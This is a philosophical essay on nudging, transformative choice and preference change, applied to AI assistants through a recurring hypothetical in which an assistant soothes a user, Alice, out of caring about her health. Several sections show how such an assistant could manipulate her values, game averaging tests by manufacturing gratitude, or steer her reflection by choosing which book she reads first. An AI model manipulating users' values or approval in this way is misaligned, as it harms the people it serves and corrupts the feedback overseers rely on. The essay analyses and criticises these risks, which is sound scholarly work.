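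An obvious fix is to ask the person before the change as well as after. The grateful parent would then have said no beforehand, so the nudge would fail the test. But the disappointed parent prefers parenthood at both times, so a push towards adoption passes the revised test even though it takes them from a life worth 120 to one worth 12. Staying childless with a slight regret looks better. This comparison assumes that the numbers measure the same thing before and after. A critic could deny that, but the person's complaint that their life has gone flat seems to describe a real loss rather than a change of scale. Under Pettigrew's own replacement, the person is still asked at both times, but answers from a weighted average of the values of all their selves.

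Readers disagree about how the 2019 draft handles such cases. Pettigrew credits it with raising the problem. Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, read it as a defence of the test, under which a nudge is acceptable if people later assent to it. The later versions are clearer on this. Both *Freedom, Transformative Experiences, Law, and Testimony* (Sunstein and Paul, 2024) and *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) call the test "indeterminate" for transformative experiences, because people might be happy either way. Sunstein and Paul think measures of welfare might settle the matter, despite serious doubts about whether such different lives can be measured on one scale.

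This extends what Sunstein said about Mary's health plan to decisions that people care about far more. It fairly describes someone who is undecided about children, but it seems too mild for the covert case. Unlike Mary, who never turned down the expensive plan, the person in that case had a preference, and the government overrode it.

Sugden thinks there is a more basic problem, because later judgements may also change. Suppose Thomas agrees to the operation and then, shortly before surgery, reads a medical website that presents the risks the other way round. He may now wish he had refused. A test that defers to Thomas needs a way to choose between his judgements at different times. His own judgements can't settle that, since each depends on how someone last described the operation to him. Alice might likewise approve of her assistant while she is on the sofa and disapprove of it in her doctor's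 waiting room.

One way out is to ask what people would prefer if they made no mistakes, their "latent preferences", but Sugden sees no psychological evidence that people have a stable set of these. Sugden's *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016) had already argued that Thaler and Sunstein moved between two readings of the test. One covers a great many nudges but no longer rebuts the charge of paternalism, and the other is meaningful but fits far fewer cases. Sunstein replied that the test was meant to limit paternalism to people's means and leave their ends alone, not to rebut that charge, much as a satnav picks the route and leaves the destination to the driver. This reply works for Luke but not for the adopting parent, whose ends changed.

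Fabian and Dold object that approval afterwards can be used to justify outright manipulation. They discuss a proposal to put smaller plates in cafeterias, on the theory that large plates trick people into taking too much. Customers were as satisfied as before, which looks like approval, but their satisfaction doesn't show whether the smaller plates removed a bias or added one. People may also use plate size to judge how much it is normal to eat, in which case the smaller plates might add a bias. Fabian and Dold would rather nudge people towards preferences they have formed by trying things out over time and noticing how they feel, though an official then has to find out which preferences those are.

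### Sour grapes

In the fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they were sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe adaptive preferences, which adjust to fit the options a person has. Elster considered these preferences suspect because they form when a person loses options and, without noticing, stops wanting them.

The economist Amartya Sen worried about how this affects measures of welfare based on how people say they feel. He cited a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers called their health ill or indifferent, but fewer than 3 per cent of the widows did, although widows generally got less food and care. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no clean water and voiced no anger about it until a government programme taught them to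 see clean water as something they could demand.

People usually cite Nussbaum's example as a warning against trusting contentment, but it also supports serving the later self. The programme changed what the women wanted, and they seem to have been better judges afterwards because they had learned that things could be different. Alice learned nothing comparable from her assistant.

In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) tells a grimmer story, which the journalist A. J. Liebling reported as true. An old clown from the Fratellini family explained on French television why good young clowns had become scarce. When he was a child, his father, "bless him", had broken his legs so that he would walk comically. The son loved the profession and was grateful.

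The father could have predicted his son's gratitude, but he obviously should not have broken the boy's legs. Howard's explanation is that the injury closes off most other lives, as the father intends, so he can't tell whether his son's future gratitude will be love of clowning or a way of coping with what is left. He therefore can't rely on that gratitude as a justification. This explanation doesn't assume that a clown's life is a bad one.

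Some adapting is sensible, however. Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many of these preferences are rational and worth pursuing. Someone too short for professional basketball who comes to love coaching has adapted, and nobody should talk her out of it. Bruckner separates the good cases from the fox's by whether the person endorses the preference. This test works reasonably well when bad luck has narrowed the options, but less well when another party has changed the person, because what she endorses may have changed too. Pettigrew notes that people's second-order preferences often shift along with their first-order ones, so the new parent both loves the child and prefers being someone who does.

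Calling a preference adaptive can also be an excuse for ignoring the person who holds it. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objected in 2009 to treating disabled people's satisfaction with their lives as sour grapes. We can call a deaf woman's preference for her own life adaptive only if we already assume that deafness is the worse option, but her testimony was supposed to help us decide whether it is. Howard adds that many of the obstacles deaf people face come from how a society treats them. Deafness was not a disability on Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, when many hearing residents there knew sign language.

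### Good to have become, bad to choose

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, argues instead that a preference can be reasonable once a person has it and still give no reason to bring it about. Suppose a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby knows that if she does, she will love the child and won't wish she had waited. She should still wait. As a mother, she would be reasonable to be glad, because she would love a particular child who would not otherwise exist. But she doesn't yet love anyone in that way, so she doesn't have that reason when she is deciding.

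Harman rejects the principle that you should prefer something now if you will reasonably prefer it later without being any worse informed. A similar principle may hold for beliefs. In forming beliefs you always aim at the truth, so you can adopt the opinion of a better-informed future self now, as you would an expert's. But what it is reasonable to want depends partly on whom you love and what kind of person you are, and those change.

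Asking which choice would leave someone gladder doesn't help either. Harman describes a mother of four who is barely managing and knows that a fifth child would make things considerably worse for the whole family. If she has the child, she will find the thought of its not existing unbearable. If she doesn't, she will be mildly satisfied that she was prudent. She would feel more strongly about having the child because she would love it, but that doesn't show that she should have it.

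Harman thinks the reasoning is sometimes sound. If she stays in to work on a paper instead of going to the cinema, she will be glad tomorrow. That is a good sign that she should stay in, because the benefit of the work explains both why she should do it and why she will be glad. The inference fails when the gladness has some other source, such as misleading evidence, attachment to someone, or being unable to identify with the person she would otherwise have been. Her clearest example is a drug that would lead her to make terrible choices but keep her happy with them and glad she took it.

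The same problem affects testimony from people who have already changed. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) defends relying on testimony about motherhood, but considers the objection that parents may be reporting how glad they are that their children exist, which is different from whether having them was a good choice.

Howard is stricter than Harman, and holds that "you'll be glad I did it" justifies nothing on its own. The decision-maker must compare the feelings each option would produce. If you would be glad to have sung at karaoke and would regret staying in your seat, you have a reason to sing. But parents deciding whether to give a deaf baby cochlear implants, which provide some hearing, must look for other reasons, because the child will probably grow up glad of either choice. The same is true of adoption, because the grateful parent would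 also have been content with no child. Harman would add that one option can be better even if the person would be equally glad of both. The fourteen-year-old, for example, would be glad either way but should still wait.

Harman's trust that we will be glad of a choice later seems right when someone is planning her own evening. Howard's suspicion of that reasoning fits better when one party changes another, particularly if the party making the change gains from the other's approval.

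### When the influencer also produced the gratitude

Parents change their children constantly and often justify it by saying the children will later approve. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin (not the Ronald Dworkin who wrote about Margo) called this "future-oriented consent". John Rawls objected with the case of a psychiatrist who gives a patient shock therapy that makes her abandon one philosophical belief for another. She sincerely holds the new belief and approves of the treatment, but Rawls thought her approval irrelevant. The psychiatrist would be justifying the treatment by her approval, which he can explain only by the treatment.

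Howard thinks Rawls draws the conclusion too quickly, since everything we value has some cause, and piano lessons also produce the taste that leads people to approve of them later. The test is whether the person can now give reasons of her own. An adult who took piano lessons can talk about the music, but if Alice can say only that she feels better, the soothing fully explains why she does.

People can also welcome a result without approving of the decision behind it. Howard imagines a parent who gambles a child's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child can be happy with the money and still think the parent should not have risked it. Much apparent gratitude for being influenced may be like this, and asking "Are you happy with how things turned out?" will not show whether the person also approves of the decision to influence them.

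Gratitude is evidence that a change was good only to the extent that people are more likely to feel it after a good change than after a bad one. Suppose a change is equally likely to be good or bad for someone, and that people thank a frank friend 90 per cent of the time after a good change and 30 per cent of the time after a bad one. Their thanks raise the chance that the change was good from 50 to 75 per cent. Now suppose an assistant is so good at making people content that they thank it 95 per cent of the time after a good change and 90 per cent after a bad one. Their thanks now raise the chance only to about 51 per cent, which is a reason to be cautious about training assistants on the ratings users give afterwards. Regret is still more informative. If a user regrets the change despite the assistant's skill, the chance that it was bad rises to about 67 per cent.

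These figures are invented, but they show why an influencer can't defend itself by citing gratitude that it controls. Even honest gratitude, like the adopting parent's, would not count as the permission that nobody asked for beforehand.

Alice's assistant may have wronged her by soothing her out of caring about her health, but it can't put that right by quietly frightening her back into caring. The contented Alice is the only Alice it can now ask, and she has a strong claim not to be changed again without being asked and against her wishes. The assistant can tell her what it did, remind her of what she first wanted and why, and let her decide whether she wants to go back.

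## Giving every past and future self a share

Both of these views let one Alice decide for all the others. If neither the Alice who made the request nor the contented Alice has a special right to decide, they might share the decision. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) treats a person as a group made up of their selves at different times. The present self chooses for the whole group, as a chief executive does for a company, until the next self takes over.

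Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a short summary of the book, offers a roughly moral reason to give past and future selves a share in my decisions. My choices today determine how my later selves will live, so I owe their values some consideration. I may owe the same to past selves whose sacrifices put me where I am.

### How the averaging works

To score an option, the person lists the ways her life might go if she takes it, which decision theorists call states. Each state includes the selves who will exist in it and how much each of them values that life. The score is:

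V(a) = Σₛ P(s given a) × [α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s)]

Here a is the option, s is a state, and P(s given a) is how likely she now thinks s is if she takes a. U₁ to Uₙ are the utilities, or numerical values, that her successive selves in s give to that state. α₁ to αₙ are the weights she gives those selves, which add up to 1 and can differ between states. She should pick the option with the highest score.

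Only her present beliefs determine the probabilities. Pettigrew argues that all beliefs aim at the truth, so if she has used her evidence well, no other self can complain. Values have no shared aim, so the sum has to include each self's values.

On this account, averaging is the right kind of compromise because it stays as close as possible to everyone's preferences. Suppose three friends rate the cinema at 3, 8 and 6 and darts at 6, 9 and 3. A group rating of 6 for the cinema and 1 for darts would be perverse, because 6 for the cinema and 4 for darts is closer to all three friends' ratings. For any group rating that isn't a weighted average of the friends' own, some other rating is closer to every one of them.

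As before, the woman who is thinking of adopting values adopting at 4 and not adopting at 7. If she adopts, her later self will value adopting at 9, and if she doesn't, her values will stay the same. If we ignore her past selves for now, her present self gets a weight of α and her later self gets 1 − α.

- Adopting scores 4α + 9(1 − α), which is 9 − 5α.
- Not adopting scores 7α + 7(1 − α), which is 7.

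Adoption wins only if α is below 0.4. This condition is easier to meet than it looks, because people usually make such choices early in life, when they have many more selves ahead of them.

Pettigrew scores each life by how highly the person who leads it values it. The self that adoption creates therefore counts only towards the score for adopting, and her opinion of a childless life doesn't count. For this reason, Pettigrew rejects "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning altogether, while Harman accepts it in some cases.

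Suppose you must take one of two pills. The first makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and the cafeteria then serves you the sorbet. The second makes you hate both, but the ice cream slightly less, and you get the ice cream. Only the second pill gets you the dessert you will prefer, but you should obviously take the first, because it leaves you eating something you love.

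### Creating an enthusiastic self

The pill is harmless, but it works by changing the person to suit the dessert. Suppose an influencer wants the woman to adopt and can raise her later self's value for it from 9 to 20. Adopting now scores 20 − 16α, which beats the 7 for staying childless whenever α is below about 0.81. A woman who gives her present self three quarters of the weight should now adopt, whereas before she would have stayed childless, even though her present values haven't changed and the influencer hasn't given her a reason.

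Giving her present self more weight only increases how enthusiastic the influencer has to make her later self. At a weight of 0.9, the later self's enthusiasm has to exceed 34, and at 0.99, it has to exceed 304. No fixed weight below 1 stops an influencer who can create enough enthusiasm.

Pettigrew discusses a similar problem, which he calls the Stoic objection. For example, an activist might have one past, one present and one future self, all with equal weights. Each self values her oppressive society at 2 as it is and would value it at 3 if her activism succeeded. If she could instead teach her future self to value the oppression at more than 5, the average would rise above 3, so averaging would favor doing that. Pettigrew finds some conclusions of this kind monstrous.

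One remedy is to give no weight to selves with abhorrent values, but a taste for fast food isn't abhorrent. So Pettigrew also suggests giving a self less weight the more its relevant values differ from those of the self now choosing. He applies this to Fernando, who can bind himself today to give a tenth of his pension to charity but knows that he will want the money back when he retires. The more strongly the older Fernando wants it, the more his preference counts, but the difference in values also reduces his weight. Pettigrew says that these two effects balance out.

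They balance only if the weight falls fast enough. In the adoption case, the woman might set her later self's weight as follows.

| Later self's value for adopting | Later self's weight | Score for adopting | Score for not adopting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.40 | 6.0 | 7 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 8.8 | 7 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 5.9 | 7 |

These weights defeat an influencer that aims for 100, but a more careful one will aim for 20. It could also change the woman slowly. She measures closeness from whoever she is at the time, so after each small change her next self is again close to her current one.

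### Who gets how much weight

Closeness of values is one of three considerations in the book. Another is closeness of mind, meaning shared memories, beliefs and experiences. This usually gives less weight to selves distant in time. The third is sacrifice. In one example, Blandine spent years preparing to be a musician, practising when she would rather have seen her friends and studying so that she could support herself. Two weeks ago she lost interest and decided to study physics. She owes her university place partly to that work, so Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give her old ambition some weight, just as a granddaughter might go to university partly because her late grandmother gave up so much for her education.

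Some apparent selves don't get a share. Bill, a lifelong atheist, is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Pettigrew doubts that Bill's values have changed and thinks fear is keeping him from acting on them. If Alice's first request for fast food likewise came from a craving rather than her values, there was no fast-food-loving Alice to consult until after months of soothing.

Pettigrew places few requirements on how people weight their past and future selves. He thinks rationality doesn't require equal weights, because a person forced to use them might feel alienated from her own decisions. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that the theory therefore gives little practical guidance, since whether Fernando should sign depends on weights that he is free to choose. Closeness of values doesn't settle the choice of weights either. Burri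 imagines Fernanda, who would like to spend the money on quirky portraits but knows that she will prefer charity when she retires. If she gives more weight to selves whose values are closer to her current ones, she should lock in the portraits. Burri thinks she could reasonably give more weight to her later self instead because its values are morally better, and the theory allows her to do so.

The same freedom would allow weights that depend on where a self's values came from. For example, a rule could require an influencer deciding whether to create an enthusiastic parent to give that parent no weight. Adopting would then score 4, however much she came to love it. But this rule would also give no weight to a later self whom the influencer had made miserable, and her misery should surely count. A better rule would exclude only the gain the influencer produced, counting the parent at 9, the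 value she would have reached without the influencer, and leaving out the other 11 points.

This would stop the influencer, but it requires knowing how the person being influenced would have developed on her own and deciding which gains to discard. A patient may value her life at 20 because of a good therapist, and it would be strange to treat that improvement as worthless. Averaging can't determine which gains to discard, because it starts from the selves' values and doesn't consider how those values arose unless someone adds a view about that.

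Pettigrew refuses to let second-order preferences, such as Alice's preference against giving in to cravings, decide the matter, because they would then have a veto over everything else a person wants. Strohmaier (2021), in a review titled *Choosing for Changing Selves*, suggests that they deserve more than the three pages the book gives them. The complaint has some force in Alice's case, because her horror at becoming indifferent to her health can lower the score she now gives to that life, but only within her present self's share.

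### Putting the selves on one scale

All these sums assume that a 9 from the later self means the same as a 9 from the present one. Pettigrew measures utility by a standard method based on gambles, which sets a person's worst outcome at 0 and her best at 10. If she is indifferent between staying childless for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, staying childless is worth 7 to her. But the choice of scale is arbitrary, as it is between Celsius and Fahrenheit, so the gambles don't show how one self's scale compares with another's.

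The simplest solution is to score every self's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 10. This would also restrain the influencer. If the later self's score can't go above 10, adoption wins only when the present self's weight is below 0.5.

Pettigrew rejects this fixed scale because of cases like that of Michael, who keeps imagining worse nightmares. Each new horror becomes his 0 and raises the score of everything above it, so his lemon ice cream gains value only because he has imagined something worse. An influencer could exploit this by describing horrors to someone until her ordinary life scored close to 10. The cap limits how much enthusiasm can raise a score, but it does so by ignoring real differences in how much people care.

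The economist John Harsanyi proposed comparing people by imagining being each of them in turn. A woman who can't know what parenthood is like will struggle to imagine being her future self as a parent. She might instead look for things that she will value equally before and after, but these are surprisingly scarce. For example, Aneri, who may join the police, expects to keep liking chocolate ice cream as much as ever. But any complete description of her life includes her job, and once she values police work more, she values every life that contains it more, whether or not that life also contains ice cream.

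Aneri can compare differences. She might judge that her opinion of life as a police officer has risen by as much as she prefers chocolate to vanilla. Two independent matches of this kind are enough to put both selves on one scale. The method seems workable for an honest person with a good memory. It is less reliable when an influencer has changed her feelings, because she may no longer remember how strong the old ones were.

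Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, thinks the problem lies in using gambles to measure an experience's value. The method measures what reaching the summit of Everest is worth to a mountaineer by having her compare a gamble with reaching it for certain. But the risk is part of what she values about the climb, so a guaranteed summit is a different experience. Similarly, a new teacher risks becoming as jaded as some of her colleagues, and she may value the job partly because she faces that risk and still helps her pupils.

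Describing the outcome as "reaching the summit after a dangerous climb" doesn't help, because a danger the climber is certain to survive isn't a danger. Asking experienced climbers for their utilities doesn't help either, because we would still need to know how they measured them. Randell accepts that some big changes, such as marrying a partner of many years, may carry little risk of this kind. Randell also accepts that some risks, such as danger to one's child, only make an experience worse.

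The objection is stronger against the measuring method than against the averaging. Pettigrew treats the gambles as a fallible instrument, like a thermometer. A better instrument might exist, though Randell doubts that the obvious alternative would work. If Randell is right, an influencer who could guarantee that the woman will love parenthood would also change what she is choosing.

Even on a single scale, the result can depend on how someone describes the options. Suppose all of a woman's selves value being Sophie's parent at 2 and not adopting her at 1. Over the years, she will grow fond of whichever temperament Sophie seems likelier to have and dread the other. In Pettigrew's example, adopting scores 2 if she lists "being Sophie's parent" as one outcome, but 0 if she lists an introverted and an extroverted Sophie separately. He proposes describing outcomes in enough detail to include everything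 that any of her selves will ever care about. That would be hard for a person to do, and an assistant that drew up the list for her would have considerable power over the result.

### From government nudges to an AI assistant

The same averaging supplies a test for nudges that change people's values. In outline, Pettigrew would have a government do the following.

1. Compare the life the person would lead if nudged with the one she would lead otherwise.
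2. Estimate how much each of her selves in each life would value that life.
3. Average those values using the weights she gives her selves before the nudge.
4. Average them again using the weights she would give them afterwards, when she will probably favour the self she has become.
5. Go ahead only if the nudged life scores higher both times.

If she hasn't settled on weights, the government needs strong evidence that she would choose ones that favour the nudge. If she and the government disagree about what is rational, for instance about how much to care about old age, her view should nearly always prevail.

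With three quarters of the weight on the present, childless self, the test blocks a push into disappointing parenthood, which scores 99 against 120 for staying childless. But it allows a push that produces a grateful parent, by 38 to 12, and Pettigrew accepts that result. The childless self would need about 97 per cent of the weight to block that second push.

Alice's assistant could run the same test. Suppose she values a life of healthy eating, worries included, at 7 throughout. She now values a contented life of fast food at 2, and would value it at 10 once soothed. She gives three quarters of the weight to whichever self is present. Before the change, the fast-food life scores (0.75 × 2) + (0.25 × 10) = 4, which is less than 7, so the assistant should leave her alone. Afterwards it would score (0.25 × 2) + (0.75 × 10) = 8, and soothing her would look justified, which is a good reason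 to check at both times. However, an assistant that could get her to value that life at more than 22 would pass both checks, so the test allows an assistant to do more to her the better it is at making her content.

An assistant that talks to Alice every day is better placed than a government both to learn her weights and to change them. People tend to give more weight to future selves they identify with, so the assistant could spend a few months helping her feel at home with the relaxed Alice she might become, and then run the test. The test would therefore have to use the weights she had before the assistant began helping her in this way.

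Pettigrew has a stronger objection to some nudges, though it doesn't come from the averaging. Suppose someone hasn't set her weights but would have set them against parenthood, and the government nudges her into becoming a parent. She may later endorse her new values, so he doesn't think the nudge violates her autonomy. He objects that governments shouldn't shape their citizens' ends, and extends this to any "actor with very significant power over my life". That plausibly includes a company whose assistant advises millions of people.

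That limit would protect Alice however happy the assistant could make her, but the averaging would add nothing to that protection. Averaging is more useful when Alice is considering a change herself and asks for help. The assistant can then explain what each of her selves could gain or lose, and let her decide how much weight to give each one.

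## Serving what the person would want on reflection

The averaging method counts whatever each of Alice's selves wants, even when a want rests on a mistake or on months of soothing. On another view, the assistant should serve what Alice would want if she knew the relevant facts and thought clearly about them. A self doesn't have authority, on this view, just because it exists at some moment.

People already rely on this idea when the facts are simple. In *Hamlet*, Gertrude drinks a cup of wine without knowing that it is poisoned. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, points out that drinking it was a mistake judged by her own preferences, since she wanted wine and did not want to poison herself. Anyone who knocked the cup out of her hand would have served those preferences.

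Appeals to reflection extend this idea from one fact to a person's whole outlook. Alice can be wrong about what to want, but she is wrong by her own standard, not her doctor's. The view may also remove the assistant's motive for soothing her. Soothing changes what she wants today, but if she would still put her health first after thinking it over with full information, soothing her doesn't help an assistant that aims to serve that considered judgement.

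Alice's two selves might agree if they were better informed. The worried Alice would learn that an occasional burger carries little risk, while the contented Alice would find out what a burger every night is doing to her arteries. If both then decided to eat burgers only on Fridays, the AI would not need to choose between them.

### Wanting to want

The simplest version uses only Alice's second-order preferences. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared two addicts who both crave a drug and take it. One hates the craving and wants to act on his desire to stay clean instead, while the other is glad to be an addict. Frankfurt thought that the unwilling addict makes his desire to stay clean more truly his own by siding with it, which leaves the craving as something that overpowers him.

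The desire that matters is the one a person wants to act on, and someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand it, but doesn't want to take the drug. Alice's first request fits this well, because she asked for help acting on her other desire instead.

But Alice's second-order preferences can change along with her first-order ones, as a new parent's often do. Once soothed, she resembles the willing addict, who wants to have the desires he has. She would therefore endorse her current preferences whether the assistant consulted her before or after she was soothed.

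Pettigrew also asks why second-order preferences should win when they conflict with first-order ones. A person can end the conflict by changing either. For example, a woman raised to think rest is shameful may wish she didn't want to rest, and it seems better for her to drop that wish than the desire to rest. Appealing to a third level, her preferences about her second-order preferences, raises the same question.

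### Asking an ideal adviser

Other philosophers appeal to a better-informed judge. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. The observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. But Firth was explaining moral judgement, and an impartial observer has no special interest in how Alice wants her own life to go. Later versions therefore start from the person's own psychology.

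Richard Brandt, who imagined the six-year-old with the roller coaster, proposed a test he called "cognitive psychotherapy" in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). The person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. The rational desires are the ones that survive. Brandt excluded pressure from rewards or admired people, and artificially induced moods such as relaxation. These exclusions rule out what Alice's assistant did, but they depend on a judgement about which influences are legitimate.

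Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead. Railton asks what the informed self would want *for* the uninformed one, because the two have different needs. For example, a fully informed Alice would not need a blood test herself, but she would want the real Alice to have one.

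This works well for Lonnie because he needs only a little medical knowledge, but less well for the woman considering adoption. If L. A. Paul is right about such choices, her adviser would have to know from experience what both lives are like. In the 1990s, David Sobel and Connie Rosati questioned whether one person could take in such different lives and still judge them fairly. An adviser who has been a devoted parent may no longer be able to feel what was good about evenings at the club, and if she forgets being a parent, she no longer has full information.

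### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known version of this idea for AI comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In its opening example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In the paper's terms, Fred's decision is to take box A, but his "volition" is for box B. An AI that gave him box A would do what he asked but wouldn't help him get the diamond.

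Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligent AI to work out the volition of humankind. The AI would predict what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer and were closer to the people they wished to be. It would act where those wishes agreed. The clause about the people we wish to be brings in Frankfurt's idea. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says Steve is a danger to others. Fred's real motive is hatred, but he sincerely believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. Without the hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so killing Steve is not part of his volition.

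Three rough measures indicate how far to trust such a prediction.

| Measure | Meaning | How it might apply to Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | How unpredictable the person's volition is | She might conclude almost anything about fast food |
| Muddle | How far it contradicts itself | She wants burgers only if the assistant soothes her |
| Distance | How hard it would be to explain to the person today | Her considered view rests on ideas she can't yet follow |

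Yudkowsky's example of muddle is a person who won't want a banana if he gets one but will complain if he doesn't. Alice's case is similar because what she wants depends on what the assistant does. When spread and muddle are too great, the AI should leave the problem open, ask a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

The proposal's use of distance makes it more cautious than its reputation suggests. Yudkowsky thinks friends should not act on a guess about each other's volition beyond the point where the other person would readily agree, because people predict each other badly and too easily find reasons to interfere. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it." An assistant following this rule could correct Alice's belief about a blood test, but it could not overrule her on the guess that a wiser Alice would thank it.

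Yudkowsky suggests that the superintelligent AI should be more willing to act on a distant self's objections than on its requests. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our far-future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a decent reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Yudkowsky was reconsidering whether this rule belonged in the AI's starting design before he finished the paper.

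The proposal also raises the conflict between earlier and later selves for humanity as a whole. Letting people inspect the predicted future and reject it could block moral progress. Yudkowsky observes that most American abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000. But without any check, nobody could stop the AI if its predictions were wrong. He considers appointing a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the outcome and answer only yes or no, but leaves open whether the AI would need one.

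### Reflection has a date and an order

An AI that serves the preferences a person would endorse still has to choose between her selves, because she endorses preferences at a particular time. Pettigrew calls this the problem of the fractured self. If people need to endorse their preferences only while they have them, a willing addict counts as running his own life, which some philosophers want to deny. If people must have endorsed them earlier, most new parents don't count as running their own lives, because they did not endorse their current preferences before the child arrived.

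The problem also affects ordinary software. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that people's higher-level goals can shift over months of using an AI. If an assistant helps Alice reflect on what she wants in January and still relies on her answer in December, it is again serving her earlier preferences, even though she had thought them through.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) doubts one possible defense, that the starting point stops mattering once reflection has gone far enough. He describes a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists without containing a false statement or a bad inference. An altruist who knows what the novel would do to him has to decide whether reading it is part of reflecting well. It looks to him like brainwashing now, though after reading it he would say that it had opened his eyes.

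What a person would want on reflection can depend on the order in which they read things, even if they read the same things either way. Suppose Alice's outlook is a point on a scale from 0, where only comfort matters, to 10, where only health does. She starts at 5 and has two books to read, one arguing for 9 and the other for 1. She dismisses any book that argues for a point more than 4 away from her own, and otherwise moves halfway towards it. If she reads the book arguing for 9 first, she moves to 7 and dismisses the other, but in the reverse order she ends up at 3.

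| | After the first book | After the second book | After many rereadings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health book first | 7 | 7 | Close to 9 |
| Comfort book first | 3 | 3 | Close to 1 |

Whichever book Alice reads first, the second is 6 points away from her own view by the time she opens it, so she dismisses it. Further reflection moves the two possible Alices' views further apart, even though both have read the same pages.

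Perhaps an ideal reasoner wouldn't dismiss a book for being far from her own view, but then someone has to say how far each book should move her. For a factual question, the better rule is the one that more often gets the facts right. Here there is no separate fact about what Alice should value to check a rule against, because her conclusion was supposed to determine it.

Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the right kind of reflection. The first ignores the person's own attitudes, for example by requiring only that she have full information, but this leaves a lot undecided, including how to weigh principles against gut feelings. The second follows her present views about how to reflect, but those may conflict or be mistaken too. The third follows the views she would hold after reflecting, but this is circular, and a process that turned her into a fanatic could easily leave her approving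 of it.

A person might still reach some conclusions in nearly every way she could reflect. Carlsmith thinks few of his plausible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, so spending his life that way would be a mistake, even if those selves disagreed about much else. Alice may similarly want to be able to climb her own stairs at seventy however she reflects, and an assistant could rely on that. Her possible selves may disagree about how much comfort to give up for it. Carlsmith treats such selves as advisers whom a person may consult but need not follow, since her choice of which to follow partly determines who she is.

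### Is there a set of true preferences to find?

The economic version of this view relies on "latent preferences", also called "purified" preferences, that lie beneath people's mistakes. Robert Sugden doubted that they exist. In a passage that Hausman quotes, Sugden, Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux describe the idea as imagining a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty human shell.

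Hausman agrees with their criticism. Experiments in behavioural economics suggest that people often form their preferences when they face a choice. Owning a coffee mug can double the value someone puts on it, and many employees join a pension scheme only because it is the default. If these employees had no firm preference about pensions beforehand, removing the effect of the default doesn't reveal one.

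This criticism doesn't apply to Gertrude's case, because correcting her belief leaves her preferences unchanged. Hausman contrasts her with a friend who is close to developing diabetes and regrets eating two helpings of chocolate mousse. The friend knew the risks when she ate it, but now says that her real self wanted to abstain. She may be right, but Hausman notes that she could also be a food lover who has never gotten over a strict upbringing. Nothing about the dinner shows that the preferences she had the next morning are the purified ones.

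Ideal adviser theories can survive part of this because they need only claim that reflection would produce a considered preference, not that Alice already has one. But if reflection produces her preference, the way she reflects helps determine it, so the order of her books matters a great deal. Given Hausman's distinction, an assistant can reasonably be confident that it is serving Alice's preferences when it corrects her false beliefs, but not when it "corrects" how much she cares.

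### Whose values go into the true self?

Many people would say that the real Alice wants to be healthy. Pettigrew describes a similar response to temptation, in which a craving has no authority because it doesn't come from the person's true self. Psychologists have studied how people decide what belongs to the true self.

In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found that people were more likely to see someone's true self in behaviour they considered good than in behaviour they considered bad. When liberals and conservatives disagreed about what was good, they tended to disagree about what expressed the true self. The pattern held whether the behaviour came from a person's beliefs or from their feelings. Frankfurt's theory doesn't predict this, because it defines the true self by the side the person takes, whatever an observer thinks of that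 side.

In *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols described people whose mental traits had changed or disappeared and asked participants how far each was still the same person. Participants thought changes to moral character affected identity more than any other change, including the loss of memories.

These experiments make an observer's confidence weaker evidence of what someone truly values. They don't show that nobody has deeper values, because they measure only what observers think. Alice's sister may sincerely believe she is reporting what the real Alice wants when she is giving her own opinion of fast food. Relatives could make the same mistake when they judge whether a brain stimulator or memory loss has made a patient less authentic. A designer who builds an assistant to serve people's true selves might give millions of users an assistant that serves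 the designer's idea of a good person, and think this respects them because calling that idea their "true" self makes it sound like their own.

### When the AI guides the reflection

No one can observe what Alice would want with full information, so the assistant has to either estimate it or help her think and see what she concludes. Helping her think gives it a great deal of power. In the example of the two books, it could determine her final view just by choosing which one to recommend first, without lying or hiding anything. If its training rewards it for satisfying her considered judgement, it has a reason to choose reading that leads her to a judgement that is easy to satisfy, just as it had a reason to soothe her.

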